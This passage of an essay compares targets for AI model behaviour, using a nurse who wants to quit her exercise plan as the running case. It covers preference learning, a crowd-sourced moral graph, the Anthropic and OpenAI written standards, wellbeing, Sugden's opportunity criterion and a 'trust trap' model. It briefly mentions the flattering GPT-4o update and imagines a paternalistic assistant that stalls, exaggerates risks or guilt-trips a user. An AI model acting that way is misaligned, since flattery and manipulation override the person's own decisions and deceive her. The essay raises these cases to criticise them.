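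1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews people about what an AI model should consider when it answers a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices she has made herself and what she paid attention to.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
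4. If a majority say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation.
5. PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, picks out the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

PageRank lets people's judgments build on each other. Suppose some people think "notice what gives you energy" is wiser than "keep every promise to yourself", and others think "ask what the promise was for" is wiser than "notice what gives you energy". The third value then gets credit from both groups, even if nobody compared it directly with "keep every promise to yourself". Klingefjord and colleagues liken this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following up the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

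The researchers tested the method on 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions: a Christian girl's about whether to have an abortion, a parent's about how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small circle of values, each supposedly wiser than the last, and the researchers ignored it.

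Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. Participants who had begun with ideological statements were as likely as the others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about.

On the abortion question, the researchers looked for signs that the method could find expertise. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These participants most often expressed a value the researchers call informed autonomy. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value, which came up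 in about 13 conversations.

People chose values that others had given for a different question about as often (38.3% of the time) as values given for their own question (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values apply to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are so general that they suit almost anything.

The high approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a gain in wisdom, and participants heard only one side. In the experiment with swapped photographs, most people defended a choice they hadn't made. Participants here might likewise endorse a well-written card without having held the value it described before the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could bias the results. A fairer test would give other participants an equally persuasive story for the opposite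 change, and interview the same people again a month later. The researchers also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so they didn't know whether users would prefer the result.

For the nurse, the graph would supply a value that other people found wise for someone giving up a resolution. That might be a sensible default for an assistant that knows nothing about her, but it isn't evidence of what she herself values.

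### Written standards in current use

Companies already use written standards to train their assistants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it calls the final authority on its vision for the model's character. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. The original version dates from May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply Anthropic's guidelines to new situations. Anthropic therefore moved away from a simple list of principles. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new approach as teaching Claude how to think as well as what to do.

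In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to work out what a person immediately wants, reading her request neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request and any unstated standards a good answer must meet. It should respect her right to make decisions about her own life and care about her wellbeing. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes the aim of supporting "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

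Anthropic warns Claude against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, but also against moralising and paternalism. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. Giving up a running plan is much less risky, so Claude should probably help the nurse, perhaps after asking what went wrong.

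OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then the user's instructions. Within those limits, the model should follow the user's instructions and consider her intention as well as her wording. It shouldn't try to change her basic goals. If a request seems to conflict with her long-term aims, the model can briefly point this out, and should then respect her decision.

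One of OpenAI's examples is close to the nurse's case. On a very hot day, a user who has said she wants to exercise more asks the model to tell her to stay in bed instead of going for a run. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the model sympathises, accepts that a rest day might be fine and suggests something less strenuous. OpenAI lists simply telling her to stay in bed as a bad reply. The nurse wants to end her plan, not skip a day, but under the same approach the model would mention her earlier goal and then help.

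Rodemann and colleagues argue for standards of this kind because they think people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them. They say developers should therefore rely on transparent principles instead of observed behaviour, and they count constitutional training as an example. An outsider can also read a constitution and object to it, which is much harder with a million ratings.

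But the principles in these documents are far less precise than an axiom such as transitivity. Two careful readers could agree that Claude should respect the nurse's autonomy and care about her wellbeing, yet disagree about whether it should ask her one question or five. The documents also aren't negotiated agreements of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Anthropic consulted external reviewers on the constitution but made the final decisions itself. It names Amanda Askell as the primary author and credits many other contributors, including several Claude models.

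A written standard doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI had already instructed its models in the Model Spec not to flatter users before it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document to guide the people who produce and rate training data, so the standard was meant to work partly through human ratings. Anthropic doesn't state in its constitution how many human ratings it still uses or how much they count. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the models' behaviour comes from the written standards and how much from what raters liked.

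### Aiming directly at wellbeing

A developer could instead aim at how well people's lives go, but would first need an account of what makes a life good. Some philosophers have argued that it is how the life feels, others that it is how far the person gets what she wants, and still others that it is whether she has things such as health, friendship and knowledge, which are good for her whether or not she wants them. The second account leads back to preferences, and the other two can disagree. If the nurse's runs make her mornings miserable but lower her blood pressure, a system that aimed at pleasant feelings might help her quit, while one that gave most weight to health would try to keep her running.

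Amartya Sen proposed judging how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. Edelman and colleagues cite London and Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which uses this idea to separate trivial benefits from help that advances a person's life plan. An assistant designed this way might help the nurse find shifts that give her time to exercise, then let her decide whether to do it.

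The usual objection to a wellbeing target is that it invites paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. If the assistant predicts that the nurse will be better off running, the target rewards it for anything that keeps her running. The assistant could put off cancelling the reminders, exaggerate the risks of stopping or make her feel guilty. Its prediction may also be wrong for her, even if it is right for most people, for example if she has a sore knee she hasn't mentioned.

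John Stuart Mill discussed a limit on such interference in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide. Philosophers now distinguish soft paternalism, stopping people who don't understand what they are doing, from hard paternalism, overruling choices they do understand. A developer could let the assistant inform the nurse but forbid it to obstruct her. The target would no longer be wellbeing alone, because her decision would override the assistant's estimate of what is good for her.

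Supporters of a wellbeing target can reply that an assistant affects people's wellbeing whether or not anyone measures it. That is a good reason to measure wellbeing when testing a product on thousands of people, but a weaker reason to let an assistant pursue it in a single conversation, where the assistant knows little about the person and may treat her objections as symptoms of the problem it is trying to fix.

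### Enlarging people's opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the critique of the "inner rational agent", proposes a standard that doesn't require judging what people want. In "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that having more options is in people's interests. A menu that contains everything on another menu and something extra is better for a person, even if they would choose one thing from it on Monday and another on Thursday. Sugden uses this idea to defend competitive markets, because they let people make any trade that everyone involved wants, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

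He has in mind a person who takes responsibility for all her choices, past and future. She doesn't regard last month's plan as her true wish and today's request as a lapse, or the other way round. An assistant that followed this approach would cancel the nurse's reminders without asking whether giving up was wise, but it would keep a copy of the plan so that she could easily start again.

The criterion compares two menus only if one contains the other. If the nurse could swap her gym membership for a swimming pass, she would lose some options and gain others, so the assistant couldn't use the criterion to decide whether to recommend the swap. The criterion also doesn't determine which options the assistant should mention first, although the order may influence her. Someone who asks for advice usually wants help narrowing her options, so the criterion suits a market better than an adviser.

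People also sometimes want fewer options. Suppose the nurse's plan had the assistant block wine deliveries on weekdays. By Sugden's criterion, the block leaves her worse off on Tuesday, even though she asked for it on Sunday. Sugden argues that people want to restrict themselves less often than many behavioural economists assume. Even if he is right, some people clearly do, and an assistant has to decide how to treat them.

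### When a society's values change

An assistant that learns a person's values can hold her back as her society changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant and the values that best suit their society keep shifting. At each step, a user's values move a little towards those that currently suit her society. They also move a little towards her assistant's picture of her values, because she trusts the assistant. The assistant keeps updating this picture, but the picture is an average of her past values, so it pulls her back towards them.

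For a single user and a steady rate of social change, the researchers calculate how far behind she ends up. If we rearrange their result and count in time steps, it is:

lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the researchers' default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind, unless the assistant also updates five times as fast, which brings the lag back to 40.

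She has little reason to stop using the assistant, because in this model people's trust depends on how well the assistant matches their values. With the default settings, she would use it more than 99% of the time, however strong its pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also simulated a sudden, extreme change in society. Users whose assistants had a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

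The model shows how such a trap could arise, but not that it will. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences the user. In this model the assistant can pull her only towards her past, so a weaker pull is necessarily better when society is changing. The model also assumes that people do best by adapting to their society, though Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. If a fashion for dangerous dieting were spreading, an assistant that slowed the nurse's adaptation to it would help her.

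Written norms can become outdated too, though the model doesn't cover them. As attitudes to drinking, weight and exercise change, advice that once seemed caring may come to seem intrusive. Developers can revise their documents, as Anthropic did. But if they followed every shift in opinion, a successful campaign could change the norms, even one that assistants had helped to spread. They need a way to tell an improvement from a fashion. Asking people whether a change would make someone wiser, as Klingefjord and colleagues did, could help if participants also heard the case against the change.

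### A person's authority over her own life

A defender of preferences can accept much of this criticism and still distrust the alternatives. Somebody has to write the norms, decide what counts as a value or define a good life, and that will often be a company. Preferences at least come from the person who has to live with the result. The nurse usually knows more than an assistant does about her knee, her shifts and her parents. Even when she is wrong about what is good for her, the decisions are hers to make, and a friend who secretly took them over would wrong her even if the results were good.

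The alternatives also seem to get some of their authority from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify norms by the agreement of the people affected, and Klingefjord and colleagues count votes. If people's judgements are too unstable to aim at directly, they may also be too unstable to choose the norms.

One reply is that people negotiating a norm consider a different question, which is how assistants should treat everyone. They decide this in advance, without a particular craving or deadline influencing them, and they have to give reasons that others could accept. This probably makes their agreement more reliable than a quick rating, but only if they have had time and information.

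A stronger reply is that the nurse's right to decide doesn't make her preferences a good target. Her right limits what others may do to her. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment isn't trying to produce as many satisfied patients as possible. If an assistant's success depends on satisfying the nurse's preferences, it can succeed by changing them, which undermines her authority. A rule requiring the assistant to follow her decisions about her own plan, without manipulating her into them, protects her better. This rule works even when she has no settled preference, because she can have the right to choose before she knows what she wants.

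The defender can answer that an assistant still needs a target when it has no explicit decision to follow, and that what the person wants is the natural choice. That is reasonable for booking a train or choosing groceries. It is less helpful for the health plan, because last month the nurse wanted the assistant to keep reminding her and today she wants it to stop. The assistant should drop the plan if she insists, because she has the right to decide, but that right doesn't settle how much the assistant should say first. A sensible default would be to ask one honest question and then do as she says, and she should be able to turn the question off.
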